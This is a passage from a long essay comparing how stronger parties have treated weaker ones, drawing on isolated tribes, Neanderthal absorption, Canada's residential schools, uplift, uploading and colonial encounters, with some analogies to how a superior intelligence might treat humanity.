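
India follows a similar policy on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have long shot arrows at most visitors. In 1880 a British officer took six of them to Port Blair, where two adults died of disease. From 1967 Indian officials and anthropologists visited with coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 some islanders took the coconuts by hand. The government nevertheless stopped the visits later in the decade, largely because of the risk of disease. It now forbids anyone to approach the island. Nobody knows how many people live there, though most estimates are between a few dozen and a few hundred.

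The ban has not kept everyone out. The islanders killed an American missionary, John Allen Chau, in 2018. In March 2025 another American landed, blew a whistle, and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke on the beach. Indian police arrested him. He doesn't seem to have met anyone, but an infected visitor could kill much of the population.

In an October 2025 report, Survival International counted at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries. It warned that half of them could disappear within ten years, and found that logging threatened nearly two-thirds. The count is uncertain because much of the evidence is footprints, abandoned shelters and aerial sightings. The forecast comes from an organisation that campaigns for these groups. But the threats are real, and in September 2025 a Peruvian government commission voted against a reserve of about 1.2 million hectares that indigenous organisations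 had been requesting for two decades.

Enforcement has worked in some places. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that FUNAI estimated an isolated population in the Massaco territory, in western Brazil, had roughly doubled since the early 1990s, to between 200 and 250 people. Automatic cameras photographed some of them collecting metal tools that agents had left out. But in the Javari Valley, near the border with Peru, poachers and illegal miners have repeatedly entered protected land. Bruno Pereira, a former head of FUNAI's work on isolated peoples, and the journalist Dom Phillips were murdered there in 2022.

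Protection can also come too late. Brazilian agents spent about 26 years watching over a man who lived alone in a patch of forest surrounded by cattle ranches. Ranchers had probably killed the rest of his people. Agents left him tools and seeds, and he made clear he didn't want company. His people died out with him in 2022, and nobody had learned what they called themselves or what language they spoke.

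In *Protecting Isolated Tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued against the no-contact policy. They thought that most isolated populations were too small and fragile to survive in the long run, and that loggers or miners would reach many of them anyway. They concluded that planned contact, with doctors who stayed long enough, would be safer than accidental contact. FUNAI and Survival International disagreed, because governments have often promised medical care and not provided it, and because the groups have shown that they want to be left alone. Walker and Hill are probably right that well-prepared contact would be better than a chance meeting with a logger. But that is a stronger reason to prepare for unavoidable contact than to seek contact out.

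These cases suggest that rules against contact can exist between very unequal societies, and that the greatest threat to those rules may be individuals on the stronger side who gain from breaking them. They also show that one breach needn't end a quarantine, since the islanders remained isolated after the visitor of 2025 left. A breach of Ball's zoo would be harder to undo, because all of humanity could learn from a single clear message that the keepers exist.

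### What a reserve, a zoo, a pet and an archive preserve

"Survival" can mean different things depending on how a stronger party conserves a species. One method is an archive, which keeps records such as a genome, a brain scan or recordings, but no living members.

| Form | Individuals | Population | Self-government | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Left to their own risks | Yes, if the area is large enough | Mostly | A living history that continues, though observers see only part of it |
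| Zoo | Fed and treated | A small one, with controlled breeding | No | Bodies and genes, but less natural behaviour |
| Pet | Well cared for if the owner is kind | Only as many as owners want | No | Little about the original species, since breeding changes it |
| Archive | No | No, unless someone revives it | No | Whatever the makers recorded |

Many animals in a reserve can die of treatable diseases even though the population survives, and a pet can live a long life with a kind owner while its wild relatives disappear. The choice between a zoo and a reserve therefore depends partly on whether one cares more about the individual animals or about the species and its freedom. Humans would probably want both medicine and self-government. A stronger party could offer both, but it would have to interfere less than a zookeeper and more than a guard at a fence.

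How a superior intelligence protects a weaker species depends partly on its motive. If it respects the species' own course, it is more likely to choose a reserve. If it enjoys the species, it is more likely to keep its members in a zoo or as pets. If it is curious, it is more likely to start with a reserve, though it might later keep only an archive.

Boa Sr, the last fluent speaker of the language Bo, died in 2010 in the Andaman Islands, which include North Sentinel. The linguist Anvita Abbi had recorded her speech and songs, and researchers can still use this archive to study some of the language, but nobody is left to say anything new in Bo. A stronger party with a complete enough record of humanity might be able to bring humans back, but it would have no reason to if it wanted only the information.

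## Absorption and enhancement

A species can disappear even if all its members live out their lives and have children. If enough of those children have a parent from a larger group, their descendants may eventually be indistinguishable from that group. Some researchers think this happened to the Neanderthals. They lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years and disappeared around 40,000 years ago, several thousand years after modern humans arrived.

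Modern humans and Neanderthals certainly had children together. People whose ancestors lived outside Africa inherited about 2% of their genomes from Neanderthals, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026), and individual shares range from 1% to 4%. Different people carry different fragments, which together cover perhaps a fifth of the Neanderthal genome. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) traces this inheritance to one period of interbreeding between about 49,000 and 45,000 years ago.

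Neanderthal DNA may have made up 6–10% of the genome in the first mixed generations, before natural selection removed the more harmful variants. Migration later reduced the share further in Europe. Tsoupas and colleagues found that it averaged 2.42% in the genomes of 102 European hunter-gatherers and 2.08% in those of 613 early farmers. The farmers' ancestors came from around Anatolia, where people had less Neanderthal ancestry.

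### Disappearance by dilution

Suppose a resident group stays the same size, and incomers supply a fraction $m$ of the ancestry of each new generation. After $t$ generations, the residents' share of the group's ancestry is

$$R_t=(1-m)^t .$$

| Ancestry that incomers supply per generation | Residents' share after 100 generations | After 200 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
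| 1% | 37% | 13% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% | Practically none |

At 25 years per generation, 500 generations is 12,500 years. A flow of 1% would hardly be noticeable at the time, since a band with 30 parents would gain one parent from outside about every 80 years.

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) applies the same formula to waves of immigration instead of generations. It models the Neanderthals as many small tribes of stable size. In each wave, modern humans replace a fraction $\chi$ of a tribe's breeding adults. The waves are at least 50 years apart, so each has time to mix in before the next arrives. After $j$ waves, Neanderthal variants make up $(1-\chi)^j$ of the tribe's genes.

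For 99% of people to carry two modern copies of a given gene, the Neanderthal share of the copies would have to fall to about 0.5%. By the paper's estimate, this would take about 103 waves if each wave replaced 5% of the adults, or roughly 10,000 years at one wave per century. Values of $\chi$ between 0.8% and 8% give times of 10,000 to 30,000 years, depending on the gap between waves.

Amadei and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of modern humans. They argue that this is reasonable because the Neanderthals numbered only a few thousand and modern humans ten to a hundred times more. In their model, genes flow only into the Neanderthal tribes, and no genetic variant affects survival or fertility. They consider this last assumption cautious, since any selection against Neanderthals would speed up the replacement. But selection against mixed children would slow it down, because the incomers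 would leave fewer descendants in the tribes they joined.

The time available is another difficulty. Sümer and colleagues put the overlap in Europe at 5,000 years or more. Over 5,000 years, a flow of 1% per generation would still leave the residents with 13% of the ancestry. Reducing their share below 1% would take about 2.3% per generation. Amadei and colleagues prefer a longer overlap, because contact in the Middle East began much earlier.

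### What the last Neanderthals' genomes show

If dilution were the main cause, late Neanderthals should have had many recent modern human ancestors. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, looked for DNA from such ancestors in remains from Belgium and France. Children inherit DNA in long stretches, which get shorter with each generation. Any modern human DNA that entered these Neanderthals' ancestry within the previous 500 generations should have left several stretches longer than one centimorgan, a unit of genetic distance. The longest candidate they found was 0.41 centimorgans.

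Researchers now have genome-wide data from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and none had a recent modern human ancestor. But all 13 modern humans from Eurasia whose genomes are more than 40,000 years old had some Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

Amadei and colleagues acknowledge that data like these seem to conflict with their model. They suggest that the late Neanderthals whom researchers can still identify came from isolated communities that the dilution had not reached. This is possible, but then some people from the period should have had a fairly even mixture of the two ancestries, and none of these 29 did. The sample is small, so a single skeleton with such a mixture could weaken this objection.

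Bossoms Mesa and colleagues offer several explanations for the one-sided pattern. One is that the children of mixed couples grew up mostly in modern human groups. That would still be a kind of absorption, but the Neanderthal groups would have shrunk instead of gradually becoming modern. Mixed children may also have been less healthy or fertile. Live Science's *Some of the last surviving Neanderthals were remarkably diverse* mentions research from 2025 suggesting that a mismatch in a gene tied to red blood cells caused women of mixed ancestry to miscarry.

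Simulations by Tsoupas and colleagues also suggest strong barriers to interbreeding. The pattern of Neanderthal ancestry across Europe fits best if fewer than 0.8% of contacts between the two groups produced fertile offspring. The model assumes that competition killed off the Neanderthals, so it can't show why they disappeared, but such a low rate makes genetic dilution an unlikely explanation.

### Competition and small numbers

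The older explanation is that modern humans outcompeted the Neanderthals. *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, from 1997, treats the two as species living off the same resources, one slightly better adapted than the other. In the model, the less well adapted species always dies out, and the more alike the two are, the longer it takes.

A dwindling share of residents isn't enough to tell absorption from competition. Suppose the groups never interbreed, but the residents raise 1% fewer surviving children per head than the incomers. The ratio of residents to incomers then falls by 1% each generation, to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations and under 1% after 500. This is the same curve as before, but the residents end up with no descendants. The incomers' advantage could be impossible to find. *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement* (2018)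 points out that it might be the sum of hundreds of tiny genetic differences, none visible to archaeologists.

Neanderthal numbers may have begun to fall before modern humans competed with them. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of Spain and Portugal in which, after a severe cold period, Neanderthals were already declining in scattered coastal refuges when modern humans arrived. The model allows for 2–6% interbreeding there. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* finds that the land suitable for Neanderthals was stable or growing while their population fell, and suggests that scattered groups may have been unable to reach the better areas or one another.

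Small numbers didn't necessarily damage the Neanderthals' genes, though. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the DNA they inherited from their mothers had become very uniform. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no build-up of harmful mutations over time, and no sign of recent inbreeding in the best-preserved genome they studied.

Modern humans did not always survive either. Sümer and colleagues studied an early modern population in Germany and Czechia that numbered only about 300 and left no known descendants. Most likely, many small Neanderthal groups died out one by one under pressure from competitors and climate, while modern human groups absorbed some individuals. The Neanderthals are therefore a better example of elimination with a little absorption than of absorption alone.

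### Absorbing a culture

A people can also lose its separate existence without genetic change, and much faster. If parents in each generation pass their language on to only half their children, an eighth of their great-grandchildren will speak it.

The psychologist John Berry classifies the outcomes for a minority by whether it keeps its own culture and whether it takes part in the wider society. Its members assimilate if they give up their culture and join the majority, and integrate if they join but keep their culture. They separate if they keep their culture and stay apart, and are marginalised if they lose it without gaining a place in the wider society.

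Berry emphasises that minorities often don't get to choose. He uses "separation" when a group wants to stay apart and "segregation" when the majority forces it to.

Only complete assimilation counts as absorption. Integration is more hopeful for the weaker side, since it allows a group to live within a stronger society while remaining distinct. In a 2006 study of more than 5,000 immigrant adolescents in 13 countries, Berry and his colleagues found that integration was the most common pattern and was associated with the best psychological adjustment. But in 2021 Kinga Bierwiaczonek and Jonas Kunst reviewed studies that followed people over time and found little evidence that integration caused the better adjustment. Integration also requires a majority that tolerates it. A people can avoid depending on that tolerance by borrowing from a stronger society without joining it, as Japan did with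 Western technology in the nineteenth century.

### Canada's residential schools

From the 1880s to the 1990s, Canada's government funded boarding schools for Indigenous children, and churches ran most of them. Duncan Campbell Scott, the senior official for Indian Affairs, told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that he meant to continue "until there is not a single Indian in Canada that has not been absorbed". That year the law gave him the power to compel attendance.

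The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada heard more than 6,000 witnesses and published its final report in 2015. It found that at least 150,000 First Nations, Métis and Inuit children had attended residential schools, which separated them from their families and punished many of them for speaking their own languages. Physical and sexual abuse was widespread, and former pupils filed nearly 38,000 injury claims over it. The commission identified about 3,200 deaths, many from tuberculosis. In about a third of these cases, neither the government nor the school had recorded the child's name. A later register lists more than 4,100 children who died.

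The commission called the policy cultural genocide, which it defined as destroying the structures and practices that allow a group to continue as a group. It distinguished this from killing the group's members or preventing them from having children.

The policy failed on its own terms. The 2021 census still counted about 1.8 million Indigenous people in Canada. But only about 237,000 people could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language, down from five years earlier. Many communities also lost much of their self-government and are still negotiating to recover it.

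Officials presented the schools as a benefit to the children. According to the commission, the teaching was often poor, and for decades many pupils spent half the day doing chores to keep the schools running. The pupils and their parents had no say in whether this was an improvement, and a weaker species might have no say either if a stronger one decided to improve it.

### Uplift

Raising an animal species to something like human intelligence is known as uplift, a word the novelist David Brin made popular. In his books, which began with *Sundiver* in 1980, humans have uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins. The older alien species require any species they uplift to serve them for 100,000 years, so enhancement is also a way of acquiring servants.

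The bioethicist George Dvorsky argued in 2008 that humans will have a duty to uplift intelligent animals once they can do it safely. He drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Dvorsky extended this to species, arguing that someone who might be born a chimpanzee would want chimpanzees to have the abilities they need to protect their interests and take part in political life.

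What the person behind the veil would choose depends largely on what that person already values. Someone who values argument and politics will want them in any body, but a chimpanzee may want fruit, company and safety, which humans could provide without altering its brain. A chimpanzee also can't agree to a change it doesn't understand. An uplifted chimpanzee might be glad of the change, but the change would also have produced that opinion.

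A defender can compare enhancement to parenting, since parents transform their children just as thoroughly without asking. The cases differ because a child needs speech for the life around it, while a wild chimpanzee has no such need.

Biologists have already taken a small step in this direction. In 2020 a team from Germany and Japan reported that marmoset foetuses given a gene found only in humans grew a larger and more folded outer layer of the brain. The team ended the pregnancies before birth because they couldn't predict how the gene would affect the animals' behaviour.

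Uplift needn't end a species. If humans altered a few chimpanzee embryos and left the wild populations alone, ordinary chimpanzees would live on as before, alongside a new species that might or might not care about them.

### Merger and uploading

Humans may be able to increase their abilities by combining with machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec made an influential case for doing so in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected machines to overtake humans at everything, and saw them as humanity's children, who would inherit its culture and develop it further than biological humans could. He thought people who wanted to join them would have to give up their bodies.

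Moravec imagines a robot surgeon operating on an awake patient. The surgeon scans a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that behaves exactly as that layer does. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program, and notices no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and moves to the next layer. By the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

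He defends this by claiming that a person is a pattern, which could also run on other hardware. The body replaces most of its atoms over the years, but the pattern persists, and nobody regards this as dying. On other hardware, a person could think thousands of times faster, keep backup copies and survive the loss of any particular body.

If Moravec is right that a person survives as long as their pattern does, the weaker party has a strong reason to accept absorption, since it would trade a fragile body for a place among the stronger. But many philosophers think that a person is a living animal, in which case the procedure would kill the patient and leave a computer running a very good imitation. An experiment couldn't easily settle this, because a perfect copy would sincerely report that it had survived whether or not the original person had. The procedure is also a long way off. In 2024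 researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

Another problem is that an uploaded mind would have to keep rewriting itself to keep up with the machines. Moravec himself accepted that it would eventually discard its old memories and interests as irrelevant, and he thought ordinary death differed from this mainly in being more sudden.

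Gradual merger also leaves almost nothing of the original. Suppose that every month an implant takes over 1% of the brain's remaining thinking. The brain's share then follows the formula for the Neanderthals, falling to 37% after 100 months and below 1% after 500, though the person might never notice a loss.

### *Childhood's End*

Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) describes an enhancement that no human chose. Huge alien ships appear over the world's cities. The visitors, known as the Overlords, abolish war and poverty but refuse to let humans travel to the stars. Most people are content, although art and science stagnate.

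Decades later, children develop strange mental powers and lose interest in their parents. Their personalities merge into a single mind, which eventually joins the Overmind, a vast intelligence that the Overlords serve. No more ordinary children are born. Some adults kill themselves and the rest die out. The children destroy the Earth as they leave.

The Overlords have been helping the children join the Overmind. They can't join it themselves, and they seem to envy the children. From the Overmind's point of view, and perhaps the children's, humanity has succeeded beyond anything it could have imagined.

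The parents regard it as the end of the human race. Their children are alive and biologically theirs, but they don't recognise their parents or want anything their parents wanted. If the children had grown just as powerful but still loved their families and told the old stories, many readers would probably see the ending as a triumph. The loss seems to come more from the broken connection between parents and children than from the scale of the change.

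### When absorption counts as survival

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit tried to specify which connections matter by distinguishing psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait, and it comes in degrees. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember almost nothing of being six, but if each day of her life was strongly connected to the one before, she is psychologically continuous with the child she was.

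Parfit thought that these relations are what matter in survival, not identity itself. He asks readers to imagine surgeons who replace some of his cells with copies of Greta Garbo's, so that he becomes a little more like her in body and mind. He survives if they replace a few cells, but not if they replace them all. It is hard to believe that one particular cell makes the difference. Parfit concluded that in the middle cases, whether the resulting person is still him can be an empty question, even for someone who knows all the facts.

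The same reasoning applies to slow absorption. In a Neanderthal tribe taking in 1% newcomers, children would learn from their parents in every generation, so continuity would never break, though connectedness with the first generation would fade to almost nothing. This happens to every people. The English of today could not talk to the English of the year 700, yet few would say that England's population died out in between. Fading connectedness alone can't make absorption a kind of death, unless ordinary historical change is also a kind of death.

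An obvious difference between these cases is whether the people concerned agreed to the change. In medicine, informed consent requires that patients understand what will happen, are competent to decide and are free to refuse. Neither the residential schools nor the Overlords obtained such consent. Moravec's patient could give it, unless everyone who stayed biological would starve, which would leave the patient little real freedom to refuse.

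Consent bears on whether the stronger party has wronged the weaker, but it doesn't settle whether anyone survives. A person can agree to die, and can also survive a change forced on them, although some forecasters of AI count drastic unwanted modification as equivalent to death. Consent is also hard to apply to groups. When a tribe slowly disappears through intermarriage, each couple may have married freely, yet nobody agreed to the tribe's disappearance.

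Genes, persons, culture and self-government can also survive separately.

| Case | Genes | Persons | Culture | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tribe that intermarriage dilutes over 500 generations | A trace survives | Nobody dies early | Probably lost | Lost |
| Residential schools, had they fully succeeded | Survive | Most survive, many with lasting harm | Lost | Lost |
| *Childhood's End* | Survive in the children for a time | The adults die out, and the children cease to be individuals | Lost | Lost |
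| Chimpanzee embryos that humans uplift | Survive with alterations | No existing animal changes | Mostly replaced | Possible, if the patrons allow it |
| Everyone freely uploads | Lost | Survive if Moravec is right about the pattern | Can survive | Can survive |

The Neanderthals' own origins may be another mixed case. *Hypothesis*, a 2026 preprint, suggests that people related to modern humans spread into Eurasia around 300,000 years ago, bringing new tools, and mixed with the locals. The resulting Neanderthals would have had about 95% local ancestry, so the locals would have largely survived genetically even though the newcomers' tools replaced theirs.

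Genes seem the least important of the four to anyone facing absorption. If aliens promised that 2% of their descendants' DNA would be human, few people would find that very comforting. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive could accept voluntary uploading and have few objections to slow dilution. Someone who cares about a people's culture and its right to govern itself could object to dilution even though it harms no individual, and would have reason to ask for guarantees before anyone uploads. A stronger party that wanted to be generous would have to find out which of these the weaker party cared about, and the weaker party's members might disagree with each other.

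## What unequal human societies did when they met

Societies of very unequal power have met many times in human history, and these meetings can test the idea that the outcome depends on what the stronger party wants. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe gave a simple version of that idea in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). Rulers who want labour or tribute need the native population alive, while settlers who want land to live on don't need the natives and find them in the way.

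Wolfe's "elimination" can mean the death of a people, but settlers can also eliminate natives by driving them out or assimilating them. He described assimilation in The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism?* as "getting rid of them by converting them into settlers".

Wolfe's best evidence comes from the southern United States, where one stronger group treated two weaker ones differently at the same time. *The Settler Complex* (Wolfe, 2013) points out that slave owners preserved enslaved Africans, though not kindly, because they were valuable property, and that the enslaved population kept growing after imports ended in 1808. Native Americans held land that planters wanted for cotton, so the government forced out about 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws, and planters brought in hundreds of thousands of slaves. White Americans also came to classify anyone with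 a single Black ancestor as Black, while a Native American's descendants could lose their status as their share of native ancestry fell.

Wolfe writes that settlers usually tried to take both the natives' land and their labour, but soon gave up on native labour in most industries. Natives could escape to people they knew, imported diseases killed many of them, and settlers did not want to depend on a population they were displacing. He mentions Andean mines and Australian cattle stations as exceptions.

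People whom colonists could not put to work at home could become useful workers far away. Colonists in Fiji dismissed the Fijians as unfit for work and imported labourers from South Asia, while planters in Queensland shipped in Fijians to avoid relying on Aboriginal people. According to *Afro-Indigenous Cosmographies of Mobility*, the Portuguese repeatedly failed to keep indigenous people in settlements on the Rio Branco, in northern Brazil. They then sent captives to work in parts of the Amazon basin they could not escape from.

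Schayegh (2024), in *Settler colonial studies*, finds that many members of the school of history Wolfe helped to found count a territory as a settler colony only if the settlers became a majority and won independence. This mostly limits the category to the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and makes the rule partly true by definition. French settlers in Algeria wanted land too, but Algerians always outnumbered them, and most of the settlers fled in 1962. A fair test has to classify the stronger party by what it wanted, regardless of the outcome.

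### Six encounters

When Columbus reached Hispaniola in 1492, its Taíno inhabitants had no steel, guns or horses. The Spanish wanted gold and people to dig for it. Columbus demanded gold as tribute, and later governors divided the Taíno among colonists, who could make them work in return for teaching them Christianity. The Taíno destroyed the first Spanish settlement, and a chief called Enriquillo held out in the mountains from 1519 until 1533, when he won a peace treaty. By then there were few Taíno left. Estimates of their number in 1492 range from tens of thousands to several million, but a Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000. Many people in the Caribbean still have some Taíno ancestry.

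Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec empire had millions of subjects, large cities and an effective tribute system, but no steel weapons or horses. Cortés wanted gold, subjects and converts. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. Smallpox then killed their new emperor and many of the city's defenders. Tenochtitlan fell in August 1521 to an army made up mostly of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs. The Spanish left many native nobles in place and collected tribute through them. The indigenous population fell steeply for a century, but more than seven million Mexicans still speak an indigenous language.

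The British settled Tasmania in 1803, roughly 10,000 years after rising seas had cut it off from the mainland. The few thousand Tasmanians fought with spears and clubs. The colonists wanted grassland for sheep, including the plains where the Tasmanians hunted kangaroos. In the war of the 1820s, the Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists, and the colonists probably killed several times as many Tasmanians. A government agent persuaded about 200 survivors to move to Flinders Island, where most of them died of disease. By 1847 only 47 remained. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend largely from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

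The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, shared Polynesian ancestors with the Māori and had lived apart from them for only a few centuries. They had given up war, and their law forbade killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori who had lost their territory in other wars seized a European ship and sailed to the islands in search of land and safety. The Moriori outnumbered them by nearly two to one, but held a council and decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest. By 1862 the Moriori population had fallen from about 1,700 to 101. The capability gap between the two peoples was small and recent, consisting mainly of experience in war and guns that Māori had bought from European traders within the previous few decades.

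In 1840, five years after the invasion of the Chatham Islands, Māori chiefs on the mainland signed the Treaty of Waitangi, in which the British Crown promised to protect their land. Settlers wanted that land, and in July 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato region. Māori fought from earthworks designed to withstand artillery, and at Gate Pā in 1864 about 230 defenders repelled some 1,700 attackers. The government confiscated more than a million hectares, and Māori lost much more through purchases, often on unfair terms. The Māori population fell from perhaps 100,000 in 1769 to about 42,000 in 1896, but it is now close to 900,000.

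Four American warships arrived in Japan in 1853 to demand access to its ports. The Western powers wanted trade and coaling stations, and they had steamships and heavy guns that Japan could not match. Japan accepted treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Two domains fought Western fleets in the early 1860s and lost, and some of their leaders concluded that Japan had to learn from the West before it could resist. They helped overthrow the shogun in 1868, in the name of the Emperor Meiji. The new government introduced conscription, modern taxes and compulsory schooling, and by 1911 it had ended the unequal treaties. It also colonized Taiwan and Korea.

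| Encounter | Capability gap | Aim of the stronger side | Disease | Resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispaniola, from 1492 | Very large | Gold and forced labour | Severe, though records of smallpox begin only in 1518 | Revolts | The Taíno disappeared as a separate society |
| Mexico, from 1519 | Large in weapons, smaller in organisation | Gold, tribute and converts | Catastrophic | A large war | Conquest, huge losses and survival under Spanish rule |
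| Tasmania, from 1803 | Very large | Grazing land | Deadliest in exile | Raids on farms | Removal and near-extinction |
| Chatham Islands, 1835 | Small and recent | Land and a refuge, then slaves | Many deaths in captivity | None, by decision | Massacre, slavery and near-extinction |
| New Zealand, from 1840 | Moderate | Land | Severe | Wars until 1872 | Loss of most land, later recovery |
| Japan, from 1853 | Moderate, and closing | Trade and ports | Little new, as smallpox and measles were already common | Brief battles, then reform | Independence |

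Wolfe's rule fits Mexico and Tasmania well, but it only partly fits New Zealand, where the settlers took most of the land without removing the people. In the Chathams, the invaders took both the land and the labour, which Wolfe thought settlers could rarely do for long, but their Moriori captives were on small islands and could not escape.

Hispaniola is the clearest failure, because the Spanish needed Taíno labour and destroyed the people who supplied it. This happened partly because no single owner had reason to make the Taíno last. The Spanish as a whole may have wanted a lasting workforce, but the colonists who controlled the workers wanted to get rich and go home. A governor could also give a colonist's workers to someone else, so colonists did best by getting as much gold as they could straight away. They could replace the Taíno with people from the Bahamas, which raiders emptied within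 about twenty years, and then with slaves whom traders brought from Africa.

### Killing and disease

The rule is about what stronger parties choose to do, so unintended deaths are weak evidence for or against it. In the Americas, such deaths probably far outnumbered killings.

Nobody knows how many people lived in the Americas in 1492. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated about 8 million in 1939, while Henry Dobyns suggested 90 million or more in 1966. In 2019 Alexander Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates to get a total of about 60 million, and estimated that the population had fallen by roughly 90% by 1600. Most of the uncertainty about the loss comes from the starting number. If 6 million people were alive in 1600, a starting population of 60 million implies a 90% loss, but a starting population of 12 million implies only 50%.

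Genetics offers a partial check on the size of the collapse, because a population that shrinks loses genetic variety. Geneticists express this as effective population size, which is roughly the number of breeding adults that would account for the variety they find, not a head count. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that it fell by an average of about 90% over the last 20 generations, with falls ranging from 59% on the Pacific coast of South America to more than 99% among some Mexican groups. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a study of DNA inherited from mothers, mostly relevant to North America, which found that the number of breeding women fell by only about half. The collapse evidently varied a lot from place to place, and the methods also differ.

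The effects of disease and cruelty are hard to separate, since hungry, exhausted or displaced people are more likely to die of an infection. They also have fewer children, and may have nobody to fetch water when a whole village falls ill at once. On Hispaniola, most of the population decline came before the first recorded smallpox epidemic, in 1518. Earlier infections may have gone unrecorded, but forced labour, hunger and violence must have done much of the damage. In Mexico, epidemics in 1520, 1545 and 1576 killed far more people than the war of conquest. These deaths were a loss to the Spanish, who lived on native tribute.

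Smaller societies have gone through the same thing more recently, and the records are better. *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* reports that diseases such as measles, influenza and tuberculosis killed 90% of the Nambikwara between 1948 and 1956, and 81.5% of the Asurini between 1953 and 1962.

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) used censuses of all 238 contacted indigenous societies in Brazil to study what happens after such a collapse. In 22 of them, the estimated population before sustained peaceful contact averaged 5.5 times the population at contact, which implies a loss of about 82%. Another sample of 24 societies shrank by a further 43% on average after contact. Yet most surviving populations were growing again within ten years. Growth in the paper's model levels off at about 2.8% a year, which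 is fast for any human population, although some groups grew partly by taking in outsiders.

A population that doubles every 25 years needs about 58 years to recover from losing 80% of its members, and about 83 years to recover from losing 90%. A new epidemic that killed 30% would cancel 13 years of growth, so a population that suffered one every decade would keep shrinking. Repeated epidemics are probably a large part of why Mexico's population fell for a century instead of a decade.

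A society's chance of survival also depends on how small its population gets. In simulations by Hamilton and colleagues, a group of two people had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while groups of more than 500 almost never did. Half of the real societies had fallen to 108 people or fewer, and a few apparently recovered from fewer than ten.

These hopeful results cover only societies that survived to appear in a modern census. Hamilton and colleagues note that about 75% of Brazil's known indigenous societies died out after European colonisation began. They found no sign that recovery was faster near towns and roads or in more recent decades, but they warn that the effect of health care may be hard to detect in such data. By contrast, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, found that epidemics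 became less deadly. In records of 117 outbreaks in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, death rates fell both over the period and with the time since a society's first peaceful contact. A stronger party that wanted to keep a weaker one alive could therefore do the most good in the first few years after contact.

### Places where settlers died

In much of Africa, disease protected the weaker side. When the Sierra Leone Company founded its colony in 1792, 72% of its European settlers died within a year. A British committee looking for somewhere to send convicts rejected an island in the Gambia River because it expected too many of them to die there, and the government chose Australia instead. Australia's healthier climate was therefore one reason Tasmanians had to face British settlers.

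*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2001) argues that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could live safely, and set up laws there that protected property. Where many of them died, they built "extractive" states such as the Belgian Congo, designed to send wealth to Europe. According to the paper, these institutions outlasted colonial rule and still affect incomes.

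Rich countries can afford better institutions, so a simple comparison would not show which causes which. Acemoglu and his co-authors used the death rates of soldiers, sailors and bishops from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century to get round this problem. If $M_i$ is settler mortality in country $i$, $R_i$ its present protection against expropriation and $y_i$ its income per person, the method has two steps:

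$$R_i=a+b\log M_i+v_i,\qquad \log y_i=c+d\,\hat R_i+e_i .$$

The first equation predicts the quality of institutions, $\hat R_i$, from old death rates. The second uses only that prediction to explain income. The terms $v_i$ and $e_i$ stand for everything else. The approach works if old death rates affect present income only through institutions. Mortality alone explained more than a quarter of the variation in institutions. The estimated effect on income implies that Nigeria could in the long run become up to seven times richer by improving its institutions to the level of Chile's.

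The main criticism concerns the death rates. Albouy (2008), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, points out that 36 of the 64 countries in the sample have rates borrowed from other countries. The rates for sixteen Latin American countries rest on the deaths of 19 bishops, which the original paper multiplied by 4.25 to match a French campaign in Mexico. The original paper also used rates from soldiers on campaign more often for countries that are now poor, and these soldiers die of disease far more often than soldiers in barracks. After Albouy corrected for the type of source and removed the borrowed rates, the link between mortality and institutions virtually disappeared.

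Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* that Albouy had thrown out almost 60% of their sample and labelled campaigns inconsistently. The three won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. The statistics blog post *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024) reported a colleague's view that many economists still had doubts about the data.

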